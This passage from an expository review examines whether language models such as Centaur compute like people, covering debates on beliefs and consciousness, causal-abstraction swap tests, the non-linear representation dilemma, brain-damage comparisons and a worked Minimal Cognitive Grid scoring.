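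Grzankowski and colleagues also consider the argument that a model lacks an ability if small changes to a problem make it fail. In a well-known riddle, for example, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon sees the boy and says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but warn that people have similar lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's.

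Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people and models make these mistakes for broadly the same reason, by jumping to a familiar answer. This is another inference from similar errors to a similar process. Their argument requires only that people make such mistakes and can still reason, so it doesn't depend on this inference.

### Beliefs without a shared mechanism

On some theories, a system can have beliefs without sharing any human mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer expects it to take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" that the queen is undefended. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs. On this view, a person and a computer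 could both believe that the queen is undefended even if they shared no algorithm.

Treating a model as if it had desires does not require inferring that it computes as a person does. A psychologist might predict Centaur's choices well by supposing that it wants points, without claiming to know how it chooses. It would be a mistake to conclude from those predictions that its "wanting" works as a person's does.

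Many philosophers find Dennett's view too generous because it may count simple chatbots as believers. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious position, which they call modest inflationism. They would credit a model with beliefs in a thin sense, such as Jerry Fodor's, where a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Researchers would have to find such a state in the model, but it would not need everything that comes with a human belief, such as discomfort when evidence contradicts it.

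de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, built a simple neural network inside that video game to show how easily the dispute becomes one about words. If anything that can run the right computation could have human-like attributes, so could a game or a pile of Lego. People might interpret the same behaviour differently in each case, so de Wynter asks researchers to state exactly what they are measuring.

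### What behaviour can show about consciousness

Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious about consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as feeling pain. Researchers often assess whether a machine is conscious by asking whether it performs the computations that consciousness requires according to a scientific theory. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this approach in 2023 and concluded that the language models of the time were not conscious.

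In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) accept that a machine with the right computations could count as conscious, but deny that we must find those computations before we attribute consciousness to it. Scientists have inferred these computations from what people do and report, not read them directly from a brain. Palminteri and Wu therefore propose a *behavioural inference principle*: we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour.

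Under this principle, matching behaviour is evidence of consciousness but not proof. Palminteri and Wu use Bayes' rule, so the conclusion also depends on how likely the system was to be conscious before the behaviour is considered, and on how common the behaviour is. We are already sure that other people can be conscious, so an eye movement may be enough to conclude that a paralysed patient is conscious. Language models are physically very different from us, and we know of no conscious machine, so we need much stronger evidence to conclude that they are conscious.

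Suppose we start with a 1% probability that a machine is conscious, and a conscious machine would have a 90% chance of describing pain convincingly. If an unconscious machine had only a 0.1% chance of doing so, a convincing description would raise the probability of consciousness to about 90%. But if the machine had learned from millions of human descriptions of pain, an unconscious one might have an 80% chance. The same description would then raise the probability to only 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of this evidence depends on what the machine learned from.

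Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, gives a reason people find this hard to accept. Until recently, only living bodies produced fluent, responsive conversation, so it was a reliable sign of an agent. Macrine argues that people still react to the sign even when they know a language model has no inner life.

Palminteri and Wu want tests that a model could not pass by imitating its training text, though they acknowledge that the right behaviour is hard to identify. They think current language models are very likely not conscious, partly because the models start each conversation afresh and can adopt any number of personas.

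Quattrociocchi and colleagues give behaviour less weight. Their argument is about judgment, but it also applies to consciousness. They describe a language model as choosing each token according to learned probabilities, with nothing in the procedure to favour a true continuation over a false one. Its apparent judgments may just be text that resembles the judgments people write down. Grzankowski and colleagues largely agree about reports of experience, because training on human reports could fully explain why a model produces them.

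But describing the process as a walk doesn't show how the model calculates each probability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that language models represent only patterns in text, not the world. Some evidence from inside networks counts against this. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* cites a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity, although it had never received a description of the board.

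Such a network represents something beyond the order of moves, but this isn't evidence that it has experiences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It credits current models with functional understanding in limited areas, including the ability to generalise and reason in several steps, but not with human-like understanding based on experience.

### Whether critics could change their minds

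Gilestro, a neurobiologist, accuses many sceptics of accepting what a machine can do but refusing to count it as evidence of intelligence, as distinct from consciousness. In this *mimicry trap*, a critic starts out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, then dismisses every impressive performance as mere imitation.

One historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had written her poems. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro argues that no poem could have persuaded him. Gilestro compares only the form of the arguments, not the injustice.

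To avoid the trap, sceptics must say in advance what evidence would change their minds. That evidence must come from a test that someone could run and that they would also accept for a person or an animal.

Critics of the first step can meet this challenge, because they can accept that a model is intelligent and still doubt that it uses the same algorithm as people. Gilestro treats objections to how a system works, rather than what it does, as a possible warning sign, but the question here is how the model works. The critics also hold claims about people to the same standard, as Townsend did when he proposed better tests of Sternberg's claim about memory search. Da Pelo and colleagues score models on Lieto's grid, where a later model could do better than Centaur.

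The charge is stronger against Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who hold that larger models produce more human-like text without becoming more human-like inside. If so, no output could count against their view. They do make some testable predictions, such as that a model given only a transcript may miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens". They acknowledge that models have become better at detecting tone, but call the improvement fragile. To answer Gilestro, they would have to say how reliable a model must be, or what researchers must find inside it, for them to change their conclusion.

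Gilestro also criticises a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with experts 85% to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. According to Gilestro, the study treated the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as a different method. This is a double standard if the question is who can rate news sources. But agreement with experts doesn't show that the models weigh evidence as experts do, since the models might have learned the sources' reputations from their training text.

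Gilestro imagines that we had found the same language model on an alien spacecraft. Many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. Gilestro grants that a system's history is evidence, and this history matters even more for claims that a model is human-like. Copying could explain why a model trained on human writing shares our belief bias, but it could not explain the same bias in an alien machine that had never encountered our writing.

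### Reading human thought as word prediction

People can also make the comparison in reverse and conclude that human thought works like a language model. Capraro (2026) calls this belief "LLMorphism", in a paper of the same name, and suggests two ways it might spread. People may notice that models write like humans and infer that humans must think like models. Terms such as "prompting" and "hallucination" may also become everyday ways of describing thought, as computer terms did earlier.

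Capraro accepts that people and models both predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The ascription fallacy, when applied to people rather than machines, is to turn these partial similarities into a general account of the mind, ignoring the body, emotions and thought without words.

Some researchers draw lessons about people from language models without making this mistake. Bengio and Conitzer, in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, hold that we can learn about our own mental lives from the models' abilities. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, argues that the models are beginning to reduce our ignorance of how the mind's machinery works. Both claims are reasonable if the models supply only how-possibly explanations.

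Capraro's objection to the inference is logical and doesn't depend on how many people make that inference. The claim that the belief is spreading needs data, as do Capraro's warnings that it could make workers seem replaceable or lead doctors to overlook what patients don't put into words. Capraro calls these effects hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or of its effects.

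The closest data come from an experiment in *Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions*. After seeing a language model's responses, people gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but considered these abilities less uniquely human. The higher ratings fit poorly with the worry that people will come to see too little mind in themselves, but neither rating measures whether people believe they think by predicting words. Capraro proposes to test this by varying people's exposure to language models and measuring whether they then describe human thought as working like a language model.

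## Evidence that would justify each step

People may believe that they think like language models without doing so. To show that a network and a person share an algorithm, researchers have to find out how each does the task. To use the network to explain the person, they also need evidence connecting the network to the human brain or human development.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
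| --- | --- | --- |
| The network uses a certain algorithm | Changing an intermediate result inside the network changes its answers as the algorithm predicts, including on new problems | The answers stay the same or change in some other way |
| People use the same algorithm | Their response times, errors and reactions to new instructions fit this algorithm but not its rivals | Problems that take the algorithm more steps are no harder for people |
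| The network explains the human mechanism | Parts of the brain do the same jobs as parts of the network, and disrupting either has matching effects | Disrupting the matching part of the brain has a different effect or none |
| A kind of training or design explains why people show a pattern | Networks that differ only in this respect differ in the pattern, and so do people | The pattern is just as strong without it |

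The first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation, requires both of the first two claims.

### Finding out what people do

Researchers can now describe parts of a network's algorithm in detail, but they may compare those parts with a human algorithm that they have only assumed. Evidence for the human algorithm has to come from experiments on people. The best experiments are those in which rival algorithms would produce different results, because a result that all of them would produce does little to favour one over another.

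Zenon Pylyshyn, who made strong equivalence the standard for models of the mind, proposed two tests for it in the 1980s. One compares the *relative difficulty* of problems. If two systems follow the same steps, the problems that take one longer should also take the other longer. Absolute speed doesn't matter, since a computer may be a million times faster than a person at every step.

Suppose a program adds in columns from the right. It carries no digits for 444 + 1, one for 449 + 1, two for 499 + 1 and three for 999 + 1, so it should take slightly longer with each carry. But most people know at once that 999 + 1 is 1,000. They are probably not adding in columns for that sum, even if they do for 647 + 285.

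This test is hard to apply to language models because they do roughly the same amount of computation for every token. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps is one measure of how much work a problem takes. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that these models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. But a problem with more parts takes more work under almost any algorithm. The agreement would be more informative on problems that rival algorithms rank differently by the work required.

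Pylyshyn's other test is whether people's beliefs and goals can alter the process. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line with the arrowheads reversed, even to people who have measured both. Pylyshyn called processes that beliefs and goals cannot alter *cognitively impenetrable* and took them to be part of the mind's fixed structure. If beliefs or goals can alter a process, a model that builds it in as a fixed operation is wrong.

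Pylyshyn applied this test to mental images. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map of an island, then imagine a speck moving between two places on it. People took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a real picture. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon changed the instructions and asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another. Distance no longer affected how long people took. A model in which people scan images at a fixed speed matches the first result but not the second.

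Researchers could compare a network with people in the same way. Suppose warning people about trick questions makes them check their answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle. If a network reasons as they do, the warning should make it check its answer too, and researchers would have to look inside the network to see whether it did.

Buller objects that evidence of this kind cannot decide between computational models unless each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of state in the brain. For example, if the same mental step could be a quick event in the brain on one occasion and a slow one on another, researchers could not infer the number of steps from a person's response time. Buller concludes that researchers have to study algorithms and brain processes together. But psychologists can rely on the weaker assumption that a given step takes about the same time on average, and they can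 test it by checking whether their estimates hold for new tasks.

### Swapping a network's intermediate results

Researchers can test more directly whether a neural network uses a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's intermediate results corresponds to some state of the network, and changing that state affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the result would affect the algorithm's answer.

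Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it adds a and b first, holds the sum in a particular group of units, and then adds c. The test has three stages:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activity of the suspected units, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity of those units with the copy.

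If the researcher is right, the network should now add 9 to 3 and answer 12.

An answer of 12 would not show that the units hold a + b, though. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. The network would therefore also answer 12 if the units held b + c or a + c. Copying from (4, 7, 9) instead would give a different answer for each sum.

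| What the units hold | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 7, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. They also point out that swapping is a better test than training a second program to work out a + b from the units' activity. A network can contain information it never uses, and replacing that information would not change its answer.

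Networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap. Researchers therefore report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same answer:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(x, s) = A(x, s)]

Here D is the set of tested pairs of inputs. N(x, s) is the network's answer to input x after researchers copy in a state from input s, and A(x, s) is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding change. The term in square brackets is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm describes the network exactly, and a lower accuracy means it describes the network approximately.

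The result depends on which pairs of inputs researchers choose. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that copying a state from an input back into the same input measures only ordinary accuracy. Copying from (2, 1, 9) into (1, 2, 3) is hardly a better test. Because a + b is 3 in both, the algorithm's answer stays at 6, and even units that play no part in the sum would pass.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with tricky combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right. Swaps showed that it partly followed a procedure that compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of the procedure. The method can therefore give a negative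 result, although accuracy alone would have ruled out the simpler network here.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then ran the addition test on it. Up to layer 4, they could replace each number separately, and by layer 11 they could replace only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the network adds a and b first fitted better than the same hypothesis for either of the other pairs, but it failed on many swaps. They infer that the network reaches different stages for different inputs, so no single order of addition describes it.

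The hypothesis that the network had already added all three numbers got a perfect score at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate, because replacing three separate numbers changes the answer exactly as replacing their sum would. Even 100% accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis if a different one would predict the same results from these swaps.

### When the mapping does the work

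A network may encode a sum across many units that also do other things, so researchers often look for weighted combinations of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for these combinations automatically.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. A child sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. Psychologists have proposed that people judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgments. A network that had learned the task held the two judgments in weighted combinations of units, rather than in separate groups of units. The network therefore follows the proposed procedure. Experiments on children are still needed to determine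 whether they follow it too.

The test can be worthless if researchers are free to choose how the algorithm maps onto the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers who allow arbitrarily complicated mappings can align any algorithm for a task with almost any network that does the task. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that each possible answer can be reached from some state of every layer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. The possible inputs must also be countable, as they are for text.

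Suppose a network has memorised every sum and never adds a and b. Its activity still identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping could recover (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) from the activity, compute 4 + 5 + 3, and put the network into a state that makes it answer 12. The network would pass every swap test even though the addition took place in the mapping.

Sutter and colleagues also produced such alignments in practice. In one task, language models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Models with random weights could not do this, but with a complicated mapping they still matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. Linear mappings, which allow only weighted sums, came close to this only with trained models.

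Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and even grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They deny that this makes a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new problems. If a child really compares two judgments of sameness, they should succeed with arrows that point up or down as well as with faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which intermediate results found with linear mappings helped to predict whether a language model would perform well on altered tasks, such as ones with prices in a different currency.

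New problems can also reveal that a network has missed a simple rule. Serre and Pavlick describe networks that were trained on simulated orbits and predicted them very accurately, but failed at related physics tasks. The networks had apparently not learned Newton's laws, although all of their training data followed those laws.

Restricting researchers to simple mappings helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear mappings can imitate the intermediate result researchers are looking for by linking unrelated features. With a more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

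Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the type of mapping in advance, testing it on inputs they did not use to find it, and repeating the search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the result is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues more generally that methods for looking inside language models are too fragile to use without severe tests of behaviour in varied settings. The paper is mainly about beliefs and intentions, but its advice applies to algorithms too. Behavioural tests seldom identify which algorithm a network uses, but they can rule out algorithms that predict the wrong answers.

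### Linking a network to the human mechanism

Even if a network and people share an algorithm, the network's parts must also correspond to parts of the brain to meet the mapping requirement. Controlled experiments can help to rule out accidental correlations between the two. Researchers can then disrupt one of the brain parts and see whether the ability changes as the network predicts.

The spaceship game makes this possible. In 2013 Ross Otto and colleagues gave people a second task that took up their working memory while they played a game of this kind. The second task made people rely less on working out where each first choice would lead, and more on repeating choices that had been rewarded. A network that explains people's choices should have a part that corresponds to working memory, and disabling that part should produce the same shift. If the network's choices just became more random,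 that would count against the explanation.

Psychologists have compared the effects of damage on people and artificial neural networks for decades. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small network to get from printed words to their meanings, then damaged it. Like some people with brain damage, it confused both words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", and words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". They had not trained it on patients' errors, so it could not have copied them. But damage to different parts of the network had similar effects, so the match did little to show which part of the brain was damaged in these patients.

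Damage is more informative when it impairs one ability and spares another. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia who had trouble telling "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues have since found units in language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Disabling a small fraction of these units severely impaired the models' language. To match Varley's patients, a model would also have to keep its ability to do sums.

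Researchers can also use networks to investigate why people show a pattern. This requires a controlled comparison, in which they change one aspect of a network's training or design and keep everything else the same. Li and Webb did this when they varied whether words had fixed roles, but they compared only networks.

A 2023 study of face recognition by Katharina Dobs and colleagues comes closer to explaining something about people, who find faces much harder to recognise upside down. It found the same effect in networks trained to tell individual faces apart. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show it, even when they had seen as many faces and learned to detect them. A network trained to distinguish models of car had similar trouble with upside-down cars. These comparisons suggest that the effect comes from learning to tell similar things apart and doesn't require a mechanism specific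 to faces.

This can explain the human effect only if the same factor matters in people. There is evidence that it does for a related effect. People usually recognise faces from their own ethnic group best, and the face networks were also worse with faces from groups they had seen less in training. In 2005 Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults from Korea who were adopted as children by white European families, and found that the adoptees recognised white faces better than Asian ones. Changing which faces a learner sees therefore has a similar effect on networks and on people.

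Binz and colleagues propose training networks with different kinds of memory on Psych-101 to find out which best describes how people process information. But all of these networks would learn to imitate the same human choices, so the one that fits best might just be the best imitator. It would be more informative to train the networks to do the tasks well, without any human data, and then compare their choices with people's.

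### Centaur on the Minimal Cognitive Grid

In *The Minimal Cognitive Grid*, Lieto tries to combine several kinds of evidence in a grid with three dimensions: the balance between functional and structural components, the range of abilities a model covers, and how well its performance matches people's, including their errors and response times. Da Pelo and colleagues turn these dimensions into numbers and use them to score Centaur on the two-step task.

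To assess structure, they list features of human learning that a model should have according to the standard theory of the task. Each feature has a weight, w, and a score, s, of 1 if the model has it and 0 if it doesn't.

| Feature | Weight | Centaur's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from each reward as it arrives | 1/3 | 0 |
| Combines the odds of each flight with the planets' values | 1/3 | 0 |
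| Keeps information in memory from the first choice until the reward | 1/6 | 1 |
| Has a memory as limited as a person's | 1/6 | 0 |

The structure score then takes three calculations:

- S = Σ ws = 1/6, or about 0.17
- functional/structural ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01) = 4.72
- structure score = (1/ratio) / (1 + 1/ratio) = 0.17

The last line simplifies to (S + 0.01)/1.01, so the structure score is almost exactly S, the weighted share of the features the model has.

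Generality is half the average score for four mental abilities plus half the score for sensing and movement. Centaur scores 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and 0 for the fourth ability, vision. It also scores 0 for sensing and movement. Its generality is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, which Da Pelo and colleagues report as 0.37.

The performance match averages the scores for accuracy and errors and leaves out response time, for which there was no suitable measure. The accuracy score is 1/(1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the difference between Centaur's negative log-likelihood of 0.51 and a reference of 0.588, shortened to 0.58. This gives 0.93. Centaur gets 1 for errors because its simulated sessions contain a human-like mixture of model-free and model-based learning. The average of the two scores is about 0.96.

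The total gives structure a weight of 0.5 and the other dimensions 0.25 each:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Raising or lowering the weights by 30% moved the total between 0.32 and 0.51.

The grid is useful because anyone who uses it must state which human features a model lacks. The total score is harder to interpret, because a model with none of these features could still score about 0.5, higher than Centaur, by covering every ability and matching human performance perfectly. Yet Da Pelo and colleagues hold that neither coverage nor performance should make up for missing mechanisms.

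The features also come from one theory, which may be wrong. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, who ran the magic-carpet experiment, reported in 2020 that people given detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices. They showed that people who misunderstood the task could appear partly model-free when they were not. If they are right, the usual theory's mixture of two kinds of learning is a poor standard for scoring models.

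Scores of 0 or 1 hide differences of degree. A model that remembered slightly more than people and one that remembered everything could both score 0 for limited memory. The formula for response times compares average times directly, so a model that took twice as long as people on every problem would score only 0.5, even though it would pass Pylyshyn's test of relative difficulty. Da Pelo and colleagues did not apply this formula to Centaur.

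The accuracy score is misleading for this task. Its formula makes sense when the reference is people's own success rate, because a model that does far better than people is unlike them. But here the reference is another model's error in predicting people, so Centaur's score goes down because it predicts people better than that model does. A model that predicted them worse by the same margin would also get 0.93, and one that only matched the reference would get 1.

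The two scores may not cover the same people. Centaur's 0.51 comes from people who played the carpet version in Feher da Silva and Hare's study. Da Pelo and colleagues do not specify whether the reference of 0.588 also includes people who played the spaceship version. This has little effect on the total. With the score of 0.61 that Binz and colleagues reported for their own specialised model on the carpet data, Centaur's total would still be 0.42.

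The zeros for learning and for combining odds with values matter much more. Centaur's weights stay fixed during the game, but the text it receives grows with every trial, so its internal activity can change after each reward. If that activity included an up-to-date value for each planet, Centaur would be learning from rewards in much the way the theory describes, but within the prompt. Credit for this would raise the total to about 0.59, or to about 0.75 if Centaur also combined these values with the odds.

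A swap could test both possibilities. In the earlier example, a lucky flight raised the blue planet's value to 0.7, and a model-based learner then preferred ship B to ship A. Researchers could replace the state in Centaur that seems to hold the blue planet's value with one from a session in which that value was 0.3. With the red planet's value still at 0.5, ship A should now be worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44, and ship B 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36, so Centaur's preference should switch to A. A purely model-free learner's preference wouldn't change, because it doesn't use the planets' values to choose a ship. If a simple mapping found on some sessions predicted such switches in many others, both zeros would have to become ones.
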